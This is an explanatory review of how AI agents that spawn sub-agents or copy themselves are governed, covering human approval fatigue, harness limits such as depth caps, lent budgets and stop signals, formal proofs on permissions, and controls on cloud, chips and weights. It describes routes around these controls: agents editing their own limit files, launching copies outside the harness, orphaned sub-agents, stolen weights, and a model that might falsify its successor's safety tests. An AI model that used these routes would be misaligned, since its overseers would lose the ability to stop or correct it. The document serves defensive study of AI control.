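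AULA therefore limits how many questions the whole group can raise. If the group exceeds the limit, the software restricts what the agents may do or stops them from creating more agents until the person has caught up. This is the right approach because the reviewer doesn't have to rush to keep up with the agents. Wang acknowledges that AESP has no such protection. An attacker who triggered 50 requests in half an hour might wear the owner down into approving a harmful one.

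AULA's software could also learn from the person's past decisions. It could become stricter by itself but would need the person's approval to become more permissive. If someone approved the same kind of request every time, the software might suggest allowing that kind automatically. But if the person had been approving requests without reading them, a long run of approvals would be weak evidence that the requests were safe, and accepting the suggestion would make those careless approvals automatic.

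#### What a mandate can miss

A mandate controls only what its writer thought to include. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives the example of an agent running an online shop, which could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved businesses. The proposed remedy is for a person or an AI model to judge the agent's conduct against a broader standard, such as not misleading customers. This would catch more problems, but it depends on the judgement that the mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.

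Agents created outside the register are a more serious gap. They would have no valid credential, so banks, airlines and other businesses that dealt only with registered agents would turn them away. But *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nothing in AULA prevents someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware. AULA can only reduce what such a copy can get from participating businesses. This might seriously hinder an agent that has to earn money and rent servers, but it would do much less against the kind of replicator Anthropic studied, which would take over household devices and need no bank account.

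The same gap can exist inside a company. If agents start sub-agents through software that does not support AULA, those sub-agents have no credential, and the mandate's limits do not bind them. A trial of AULA is running in simulation on a supercomputer but has no published results yet, so it is unclear how much harm AULA would prevent.

Advance mandates work well for the invoice job, because the sub-agents share a model, stay on the company's server and finish the same day. They work much less well for creating a new kind of agent or copying weights to another organisation's machine, because the person signing has little basis for predicting what will happen.

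### How carefully people review

The obvious objection to any approval rule is that people will approve nearly everything without reading it, so the rule will cause delay and give a false sense of safety. Evidence from coding agents largely supports this worry.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came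 after 50 or more other requests.

The study may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers, they would miss more than half. In the 120-agent example, 70 of the 81 requests in the last generation would come after the fiftieth request overall, when the testers performed worst.

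*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

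Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the extra approvals, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would justify some of them. Even the most experienced reviewers formally approved fewer than half of the submissions, so approval was far from automatic. This may be because a finished piece of code gives a reviewer more to examine than a one-line request does.

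Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

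#### What developers say they want

Developers care about keeping control over AI. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI involved in their work, and sorted 1,535 answers into five levels, from no AI at all to full automation. In 74% of the answers, the most the developer would accept was for AI to do the work and a person to approve it before it took effect. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless someone objected, and in 16% it could act with little or no human involvement.

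Developers typically accepted AI that wrote and tested code under their supervision, but wanted only suggestions from it when designing systems or mentoring colleagues. They were less willing to let AI carry out a task when they felt more accountable for it, and more willing to let AI make the decisions when the task was more mentally demanding.

This last finding is a problem for human approval, because reviewing 120 requests is demanding work that a tired reviewer might want to hand over. The survey did not ask about creating agents, and all the participants worked for one company that is enthusiastic about AI. Still, if most developers want to approve an agent's work and many approve its actions without reading the requests, the problem is more how tools ask for approval than a lack of interest in control.

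#### Whether approval is still worth having

In Anthropic's data, users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to review a plan for a whole piece of work more carefully than each step in it. Asking them to approve a mandate or a generation may therefore lead to more careful decisions than asking them to approve 120 separate agents. However, users may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

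Organisations can also measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting requests that a reviewer ought to refuse and counting how many get through. A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would catch about three of every 20 planted requests. The organisation should also set a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slow the agents down or add more reviewers. These measures take time, but without them a company could not know whether its approvals were meaningful.

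Even careless approval slows the growth of an agent population. A person who spends two minutes on each new agent can approve at most 30 an hour, however fast the population would otherwise grow. Someone who clicks "yes" every five seconds can approve 720. Such hasty approval is a poor safeguard against a single harmful agent, but it makes growth linear instead of exponential, which gives other people time to notice. Approval by generation or by mandate offers this protection only if it comes with a firm limit on the total number of agents.

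The main alternative is to let another AI system do the checking. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check also allows or blocks Claude's attempts to start a sub-agent, so on these plans a sub-agent can now start without human approval.

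For routine sub-agents, this is probably safer than asking a person who no longer reads the requests. But in tests on 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, an earlier version of the check let 17% through. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. This matters for a rule requiring explicit approval, because the same error could turn a deadline into permission to create more agents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

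An automated check could read every request first and pass only the unusual or serious ones to a person, who would then have time to read them properly. This would satisfy a rule that allows advance mandates, as long as a person had set the limits the check applies, but not a rule that requires a human decision for every new agent. That stricter rule might well be less safe, given how the testers performed.

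### Approving a successor model

A company might create thousands of sub-agents in a day, but it releases a major new model only every few months. It can therefore spend weeks deciding whether to approve a successor model, so approval fatigue is less of a problem. But the decision has much larger consequences, because one approval covers every instance that will ever run on the new weights.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, started from the Beijing statement and observed that it was unclear what would make human approval meaningful. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include two of the Fudan researchers who had tested whether models could copy themselves. It recommends four safeguards:

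1. Developers should thoroughly understand how their AI systems are trained and tested, and what evidence shows that they are safe.
2. Developers should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
3. Developers should quickly tell their own governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
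4. Developers should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software, including model weights.

The first two should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when losing AI agents in its software research would reduce the company's productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. Claude Code already writes most of Anthropic's new code, which suggests Anthropic may be near or past this point. But the share of code doesn't show how much slower the work would be without AI.

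The other two safeguards can come later, but they should be ready before AI agents become able to reach catastrophic abilities in about a year with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues were unsure whether agents would ever be able to do this, but noted that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

The first safeguard does the most to make approval meaningful. Suppose a model writes the training code for its successor, generates the data, runs the safety tests and summarises the results. A manager who reads the summary and signs has given explicit approval, but has relied entirely on the older model's account. If that model were flawed, it could have falsified an experiment or failed to report bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues therefore say developers must understand the details as well as know them. Developers should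 not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

This is a much higher standard than reading a request for a sub-agent, and later research has shown that it is harder to meet than it first appeared. Clymer and colleagues recommend inspecting the training data, but inspection did not stop the destructive habit in Dang and colleagues' experiment from passing to the student model. A reviewer therefore also needs to know which models produced the data, which models graded the new model's answers, and what faults those models are known to have.

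A company could require approval before training starts, before staff and other AI systems begin to use the model internally, or before public release. Public release is too late to be the only checkpoint, because by then the model may have spent months writing code and training data for its successor. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies were using internally.

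Before training, reviewers can't test the finished model, but they can set a budget, name the people responsible and specify the tests the model must pass. They can then use the results to decide whether to approve internal use. An agent that starts its own training run would bypass both approvals, so they depend on the ability to notice when agents use computing power for something nobody requested.

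Because the people who approve new models make so few decisions, pressure to keep up with competitors is more likely to be a problem for them than fatigue. Clymer and colleagues expect this pressure to also lead companies to hand more of their research to AI. In describing their four safeguards, they don't say who inside a company may refuse a new model, or whether that person must be independent of the team that built it, but they suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

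## Limits built into agent software

A model can only request a sub-agent, and its harness then carries out or refuses the request. Developers can therefore build limits into the harness that apply to every request without taking up a reviewer's time. An advance mandate relies on such limits. More and more agents need these limits. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that delegation to sub-agents was emerging as a standard tool.

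### Runaway costs and orphaned sub-agents

These limits mostly address accidents. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up costs their users had not intended. The cases come from public GitHub bug reports on 21 projects. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. In another, Claude Code got stuck in a loop while condensing a long conversation and cost a user $235 in four days.

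Khan also found 47 reports that mostly described a missing spending limit without a specific overrun, and sorted all 110 by cause. The largest group, 27 reports, involved agents that kept retrying something, and another 11 involved work that agents had passed to sub-agents. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with the first. They also don't measure how common overruns are, since Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported such problems.

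A spending limit can fail when several sub-agents check the balance at once. Suppose a job has $10 left and five sub-agents, each about to spend $4, check the balance at the same moment. Each check shows enough money, so together they spend $20. Khan reproduced this mistake in a test program, which exceeded its limit in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the shared balance properly never exceeded it in 30 runs each. One of them made each sub-agent check the balance and deduct its spending before the next could check.

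Large companies also have trouble with AI costs. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* reports that Amazon staff called some overruns "catastrophically expensive" and blamed them on deployment mistakes and a lack of spending controls.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, describes sub-agents that carry on unseen after somebody shuts down their supervisor. These orphaned sub-agents can keep spending money and changing files even though nobody is waiting for their results. They are a sign that the organisation doesn't keep track of which agents exist and what started them.

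### How each limit works

To enforce a depth cap, the harness tracks each agent's generation. An agent whose generation has reached the cap doesn't get the tool for starting others, so it has to do its work itself. This stops endless chains, but the total number of agents can still be large. With a cap of two generations and no other limit, an agent could start 100 sub-agents that each start 100 more, for a total of 10,100 sub-agents.

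A second cap, on the number of children each agent may have, makes the total finite. It can still be very large, as this table of the maximum number of sub-agents shows:

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 111,110 |
| 20 | 20 | 420 | 8,420 | 3,368,420 |

A user who allows each agent five children, for up to five generations, may not realise that these modest-looking settings together permit almost 4,000 sub-agents.

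A third cap limits how many agents can run at once. The harness counts the running agents across the whole tree and refuses new requests while the count is at the limit. This protects the machine from overload and makes the total number of agents started grow linearly instead of exponentially. But the total still has no limit, because every agent that finishes makes room for another. If 20 agents can run at once and each takes five minutes, the harness can start 240 an hour, or 5,760 a day.

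#### Permissions that only narrow

The harness can also refuse to give a new agent any permission its parent lacks. For example, an agent that may read and change the files in a folder could start a sub-agent that may only read them. None of that sub-agent's descendants could then change the files.

Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from asking a more powerful agent for help. An agent that can't make payments might ask one that can, and the second agent might assume that somebody had authorised the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends checking authority when an agent starts and again at every sensitive action. It also recommends that withdrawing a permission should interrupt agents already running, since a long job may otherwise continue for hours with access that its owner has taken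 away.

#### Budgets that a parent lends

Under a lending rule, a parent gives up part of its own budget whenever it starts a child. Suppose an agent may make 1,000 calls to the model. It lends 300 to each of three children and keeps 100. A child that starts its own children has to lend them part of its 300, so the whole tree can never make more than 1,000 calls. If each agent needs at least one call, the budget also limits the tree to 1,000 agents over its whole life. A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit that total. The harness has to deduct each loan immediately, or several children could borrow the same calls.

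Limiting the number of calls doesn't reliably limit spending, because some calls cost far more than others. In Khan's tests, programs that limited only the number of steps spent up to 14 times the intended amount. Programs that added up the cost after each call did better, but could let through one call too many. The harness has to estimate a call's cost in advance and reserve that amount if it is to refuse the call before it breaks the limit. Khan's own software did this and stayed within the limit, but its default settings reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost. This method is also unreliable for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, since the harness can't predict how much there will be.

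#### Stop signals and time limits

To stop a whole tree of agents, the harness needs a record of which agent started which. When someone stops an agent, the harness can use this record to find and stop all its descendants. It should block new sub-agents first, because an agent could otherwise start one too late for the stop signal to reach it.

A time limit is a useful backup if the signal doesn't arrive, since an orphaned agent with a 15-minute limit will stop on its own. However, an agent in its fourteenth minute could start a replacement with a new 15-minute limit, and the replacement could do the same, so a child's deadline should never be later than its parent's.

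### Current settings and who can change them

The main products use different combinations of these limits, and some have changed theirs recently. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists the defaults for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists the defaults for Codex, the company's coding agent, as of June 2026. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* covers a service that runs agents automatically in response to events in a software project, such as a bug report. Claude Code's *Create custom subagents* gives the current rules for Anthropic's coding agent.

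| Product | Default depth | Default limit on children | Default limit on agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent | 8 per parent, with no shared limit for the tree |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | None listed | 6 open sub-agents |
| Codex, September 2026 | None listed | None listed | Codex chooses |
| GitHub | None listed | 1 agent assignment | 1 agent job for each AI engine |
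| Claude Code | 3 | None listed | 20 per session |

OpenClaw is the most permissive of these. Its limit of five applies only to active children, so its defaults allow 3,905 sub-agents to exist at once, and new ones can replace those that finish. Its limit of eight running agents doesn't reduce this number, because it applies to each parent separately.

The limits on sub-agents in OpenAI's Codex are design choices that the company can change. In June 2026, Codex by default did not let sub-agents start other sub-agents, and it started sub-agents only when a user explicitly asked. OpenAI warned that allowing more levels of sub-agents could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. By September, OpenAI no longer listed a setting for the number of levels, although this doesn't prove that Codex has no such limit. By then, Codex could also start sub-agents when a project's instruction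 file called for them. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the model could delegate on its own initiative at the highest reasoning setting.

GitHub says it limits each agent to one assignment because an agent could otherwise start three others, each of which could start three more. After ten generations, the latest generation alone would have 59,049 agents. The limit keeps the reproduction number from exceeding 1, so the population doesn't grow, but a chain of single agents could still continue indefinitely. GitHub therefore also ends an agent's work after 20 minutes by default.

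Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session, so it restricts the tree more tightly than OpenClaw's limit for each parent. When a request would exceed it, the harness returns an error with an instruction not to retry. There is no limit on the total number of sub-agents Claude can create over a session. The limit of 20 doesn't apply in a high-effort mode called ultracode, and Claude can resume finished sub-agents even if that takes the number above 20. Claude Code's separate features for running teams of agents have their own limits.

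In all four products, the person who sets up the agents can change the main limits. A Claude Code user can change both the depth and the number running at once by editing a settings file. A GitHub user can raise the number of agent assignments from one to three with a single line. Some limits are harder to change. OpenClaw accepts no depth above 5 and no more than 20 children per agent, and nobody can switch off GitHub's ten-second pause between agent assignments. GitHub projects can also require a named person's approval before an agent starts another workflow. The adjustable limits protect users mainly from accidents and do little to stop someone who wants a large number of agents.

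These numeric limits don't restrict what sub-agents can access. In Codex, a sub-agent inherits its parent's sandbox rules, so a distant descendant may have as much access as the first agent unless somebody has restricted it. In OpenClaw, an agent can fall back on a shared set of logins, and no setting prevents this.

An agent might also change its own limits, since coding agents edit files and several of these limits are lines in a file. The harness therefore has to keep those lines where the agent can't edit them.

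### Proofs about inherited permissions

L3M, a harness that researchers at Amazon described in September 2026, is designed around this separation. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. If a programmer's change breaks one of the proofs, the program won't build.

A person starts by listing the first agent's permissions, such as which folders it may change, which websites it may contact and whether it may start other agents. Under L3M, an agent may be allowed to start no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or children that persist. The harness keeps each agent's permissions where agents can't edit them and refuses to give a child broader permissions than its parent has. It handles budgets, counted in calls to the model, in the same way. A child can borrow only what its parent has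 left, and the parent gets the loan back when the harness retires the child. Retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest.

The theorem in *L3M* limits a descendant's permissions to the first agent's written permissions plus the branches (separate versions of the project's files) and mailboxes of the ancestors in between. The designers wanted to prove a stricter limit, the first agent's written permissions alone. *L3M* explains that this limit doesn't hold because each agent gives its children access to its own branch, and the first agent's list doesn't mention those later branches.

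The theorem doesn't guarantee that every agent will stay within its parent's permissions. A grandparent can later give a grandchild a permission the parent lacks, because the harness checks the new grant against the grandparent's permissions. The theorem also doesn't cover permissions that a person adds later. The proof about budgets covers a single round of loans, so later loans and repayments would need a further proof.

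These guarantees hold even if an attacker controls everything the model does, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The software still grants only the requests that the model's permissions allow. This protects much better than an instruction not to start more agents, which a hijacked model would not follow.

The guarantees depend on trusting Lean itself, the Linux operating system, a few small C programs, the version-control program Git, the model provider and the person who writes the first list. If that person allows unrestricted use of the command line, the argument that the agent can't get out no longer applies. Each proof covers only one check. The designers argue that the checks together make the system secure, but they haven't proved it.

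Narrowing also doesn't solve the problem in Zhu and Wang's example, where one agent can read sensitive data and another can send messages out. By default, L3M doesn't let two children of the same parent write to each other, but both can write to the parent, so the data could still get out if the parent passed it on. The designers suggest a stricter arrangement in which the agent with the private data can send the other only messages of a fixed length. If it sent a single 500-byte message, at most 500 bytes of private information could leak, however much the second agent then sent out. This assumes that the two agents can't communicate in any other way, including through the timing of messages, and L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

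### Making each delegation smaller

A depth cap restricts useful and useless delegation alike. It might stop an agent from sensibly splitting a large job at the fourth level, yet allow three levels of agents that only pass the same job down. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tried to target the useless kind directly in *LCM*. Their system, Lossless Context Management, mainly helps agents keep track of very long conversations, but it also has a rule to prevent endless delegation.

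A sub-agent that asks to start another must state what work it will hand over and what it will keep. If it can't name anything it will keep, the harness refuses the request and instructs it to do the work itself. For example, a sub-agent that has to check 40 contracts may hand over 20 of them, but not all 40.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this guarantees any chain will end, even without a depth cap, because every delegation leaves less to do. The argument works for the contracts, because if each agent in a chain keeps at least one, the chain can't have more than 40 agents. It works less well for tasks that don't come in countable pieces, since each agent in turn could keep "a final review" and hand over everything else. The guarantee therefore assumes that what agents say they will keep is real work, and that they can't divide the task forever.

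The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, or to agents that only read and can't start others. More importantly, it doesn't apply when an agent splits its work into independent parts for sub-agents to run in parallel. Those sub-agents can split their parts again, so the tree of agents can become wide as well as deep. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this has never run out of control in their use, probably because each part was smaller than the whole.

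Their evaluation also produced no runaway delegation. But it used questions about long texts and was not designed to provoke the problem, so it provides little evidence about agents that have faulty instructions or have been hijacked. The rule looks like an easy and sensible defence against agents that merely pass work along. Combining it with a lent budget would be safer, because the budget limits the total even when an agent describes its work inaccurately.

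### Charging for the right to act

All the limits described so far restrict sub-agents whether or not they can do damage. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, by Molly Wang, proposes a risk budget that lets agents start others freely inside a sandbox and deducts from it only when one of them is about to act outside the sandbox. This works whether or not the reproduction number of authorised agents is kept below 1, which is a separate safeguard.

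Before the job starts, somebody defines what counts as a catastrophe and sets a budget for the highest acceptable chance of one over the whole job, say 1%. When an agent asks to do something irreversible, such as sending data out or changing a live service, software called the governor needs an upper limit on the chance that the action will cause the catastrophe. If that limit is 0.2%, the governor deducts 0.2 percentage points from the budget as it approves the request. Five such requests would use up the budget, and the governor would refuse a sixth. Rejected requests don't reduce the budget, but a second attempt at an action that has already gone ahead requires another deduction.

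The guarantee follows from a basic rule of probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the charges a₁, a₂ and so on are all valid and the budget is δ, then

P(any catastrophe) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ

This holds for a tree of any size or depth. Unlike the results of Wang's population model, it also holds when failures are linked. A parent can divide its risk budget among its children, as long as the shares add up to no more than the parent had.

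Charging late leaves much more room to explore. Suppose an agent starts 50 sub-agents to look for different solutions and uses the best one. If the harness charged 0.2% for each sub-agent at the start, the search would need a risk budget of 10%. If it charged only for the sub-agent that acts, the search would need 0.2%. Wang proves that, with the same charges and limits on computing power, late charging allows every plan that early charging allows, and sometimes better ones.

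The guarantee depends on accurate charges, which must account for how the agent came to make the request. Suppose half of all candidate actions are harmless and half have a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that assigns each one a 0.2% risk is right on average. But if the agent tends to pick the difficult cases, and these are the dangerous ones, all five approved actions may each carry a 0.4% risk. The budget would show a total of 1% when the true risk was close to 2%.

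Such small probabilities would be hard to establish for real agents. To be 95% confident that an action causes a catastrophe less than 0.2% of the time, testers would need about 1,500 catastrophe-free trials, and the trials would have to resemble the cases in which agents make the request. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* contains simulations but no tests of deployed agents, and it notes that a score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself.

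The sandbox also has to work. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July 2026 test, but they attacked Hugging Face. Under Wang's scheme, a harness that treated their environment as a secure sandbox would not have counted the attack against them.

For now, the most useful part of the proposal is probably the separation between starting agents and giving them the power to act. A company can adopt that without knowing exact probabilities. For example, it can let sub-agents work on copies of its files and require approval before any of them changes the originals.

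### Agents that run outside the software

These limits apply only to agents running inside software that enforces them. An agent with access to an ordinary command line might start a second copy of its own program instead of asking the harness for a sub-agent. Unless the software prevents this, the copy would be a separate session that starts at depth 0 with its own 20 places. L3M blocks this by letting its agents run only a fixed list of programs, unless a person has granted them more.

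An agent can also legitimately pass work outside the software that limits it. If a company's agent passes a task to a supplier's agent, the supplier's software decides how many sub-agents to start, and the company's stop signal doesn't reach them. A person can also remove a limit from an open-source program such as OpenClaw by editing its code.

None of these limits apply to a copy that an agent makes of itself on another machine. A copy like those in Air and colleagues' experiment doesn't draw on a parent's budget and isn't in anyone's record of running agents, so a stop signal would not reach it.

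Khan points out that a spending cap on the model provider's servers is harder to escape, because no change to the user's software can remove it. Spending by a copy that uses the same account would count toward the same cap wherever the copy ran, but a copy that runs its own weights doesn't need an account with a model provider.

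## Controls on computing power, weights and accounts

An agent that copies itself out of the software that limits it still needs a processor. Somebody has to pay for that processor and its electricity, even if the owner doesn't know the copy is there. Organisations that control the machines, the weights or the money can therefore stop a copy, whatever its instructions are.

| Who or what has control | What it can observe | What it can do | In use today? | Can it tell an approved sub-agent from an unapproved copy? |
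|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Every instance on its own servers and every request to its model | Cap or stop instances, close accounts | Yes | On its own servers, if it keeps good records |
| Cloud company | The customer's account, machines and hours of use | Set quotas, refuse customers, close accounts | Yes, with varying identity checks | Not without further information |
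| Monitoring hardware | An agent's traffic and the software it runs in | Block requests, isolate the agent | Since September 2026, as an option | Yes, if each agent has its own identity |
| Chip that needs a licence | Whether its licence is still valid | Slow down or stop | Only in proposals | No |
| Bank or payment company | The account's owner and payments | Refuse an account or a payment | Yes, for people and companies | Not without further information |

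### Developers

The developer of a closed model has the most information about its instances because it starts every one on servers that it owns or rents. It can record which job each instance belongs to, cap the total number and stop any instance that has no matching job. Approved sub-agents would appear in that record, so the developer could identify an unapproved copy by its absence, unless the agent that made the copy could also change the record.

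The developer knows less about agents that customers run. A customer's harness might start ten sub-agents that all send requests through the same account, and to the developer they would look much like one busy agent. A limit on each account's use restrains them however many there are, and closing the account stops them all.

These powers last only as long as nobody steals the weights, because the developer has no control over the machines on which a stolen model runs. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments help to protect weights from theft. One simple precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that store the weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, which gives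 staff time to notice.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company can cut off any model that customers run on its computers, including open-weight and stolen ones. It knows who opened the account, how many processors the customer is renting and for how long, but it usually doesn't look at what the customer does with them.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models already in use, describes proposals for cloud companies to act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying customers and enforcing rules. These proposals would fit the Beijing statement, in which IDAIS asked governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, partly so that governments could stop people from running dangerous models.

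Most of these proposals are modeled on the rule that banks must know who their customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a cloud company would check who owns and runs any business that wants a large amount of computing power, and what the business wants it for. The company would also add up the customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. It could do this without reading the customer's data or code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring cloud companies to refuse large-scale computing power to anyone they have not verified.

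These thresholds work better for successor models than for copies, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and running a copy may take only one. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running it for a month would use about 730 chip-hours, so if the threshold were 100,000 chip-hours a month, a customer could run more than 130 copies without reaching it. A customer could also split a larger number of copies among several companies, since each company counts only the hours on its own machines.

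A cloud company might instead look for suspicious patterns in how customers use its processors. Software can distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that even heavy misuse of a running model would stand out from ordinary demand. Telling an approved sub-agent from an unapproved copy is harder still, because the two may carry out exactly the same computations. The company could learn more by reading the requests sent to each customer's model, but *Beyond Training* points out that this would intrude on privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

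#### The stalled American rule on customer identity

The United States appears to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a presidential order of January 2021 told the Secretary of Commerce to propose one. The department published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step after the public consultation closed on 29 April 2024.

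Under the proposal, American cloud companies would verify the identities of their foreign customers. They would also tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then block certain customers or set conditions for them, according to the law firm WSGR.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, supported the aim but objected to how much information the rule would collect. Its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* explains that companies would have to ask American users to prove they were American. Companies would also have to keep foreign users' payment details, phone numbers and the date and time of every visit. The group argued that the duty to report customers who train large models conflicted with a federal privacy law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce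 (2024) called customer checks expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale.

The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but its second objection is partly valid for replication. An agent that works from its owner's account would pass every check, because the company would verify only the owner. The duty to report covers training, so a thousand copies of an existing model would not trigger it. The rule would be more useful against an agent that tries to rent servers for itself, because the agent would need a convincing false identity or a person willing to lend it a real one.

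#### The chip-access rule

A different American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns remote access to advanced chips, which generally means renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously treated such rentals as a service that export controls did not cover.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another listed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing a chip can do. That is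 about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers companies that rent through an intermediary, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises operators that they may need to investigate their customers' customers. Suppliers must also ask data centres about this, and must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre can't or won't answer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

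The purpose is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, not to control replication. Under this part of the rule, a data centre needs no licence to rent 1,000 chips to an American company whose agents copy themselves, but it needs one to rent them to a Chinese company that uses no agents. The threshold is also too high to affect most copying. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2, the large model that directed the spread in Anthropic's simulation, would need 19 H100 chips just to hold its weights. The 750 chips could hold 39 copies of it, or 750 copies of a model that fits on one chip.

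Still, some features of the rule would suit a law on replication. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, and it can require new permission when the use of installed chips changes. It also shows that the American government is willing to regulate the rental of computing power, though its authority to do so is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

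### Controls built into hardware

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. NVIDIA (2026) referred to recent cases in which agents had broken out of test environments and argued that agents need controls that don't rely on their good behaviour.

The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox and controls which files, networks and programs it can use. Sentry is a monitor that runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), this processor sits between the agent and its model in Nvidia's own server design, so an agent that takes over the main processor still can't reach the model without going through Sentry.

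*Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, a technical account by NVIDIA (2026), describes how this works. A gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another component examines the memory of the agent's runtime environment, which can reveal tampering. The rules can also require the agent's software package to match an approved digital fingerprint. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it breaks the rules.

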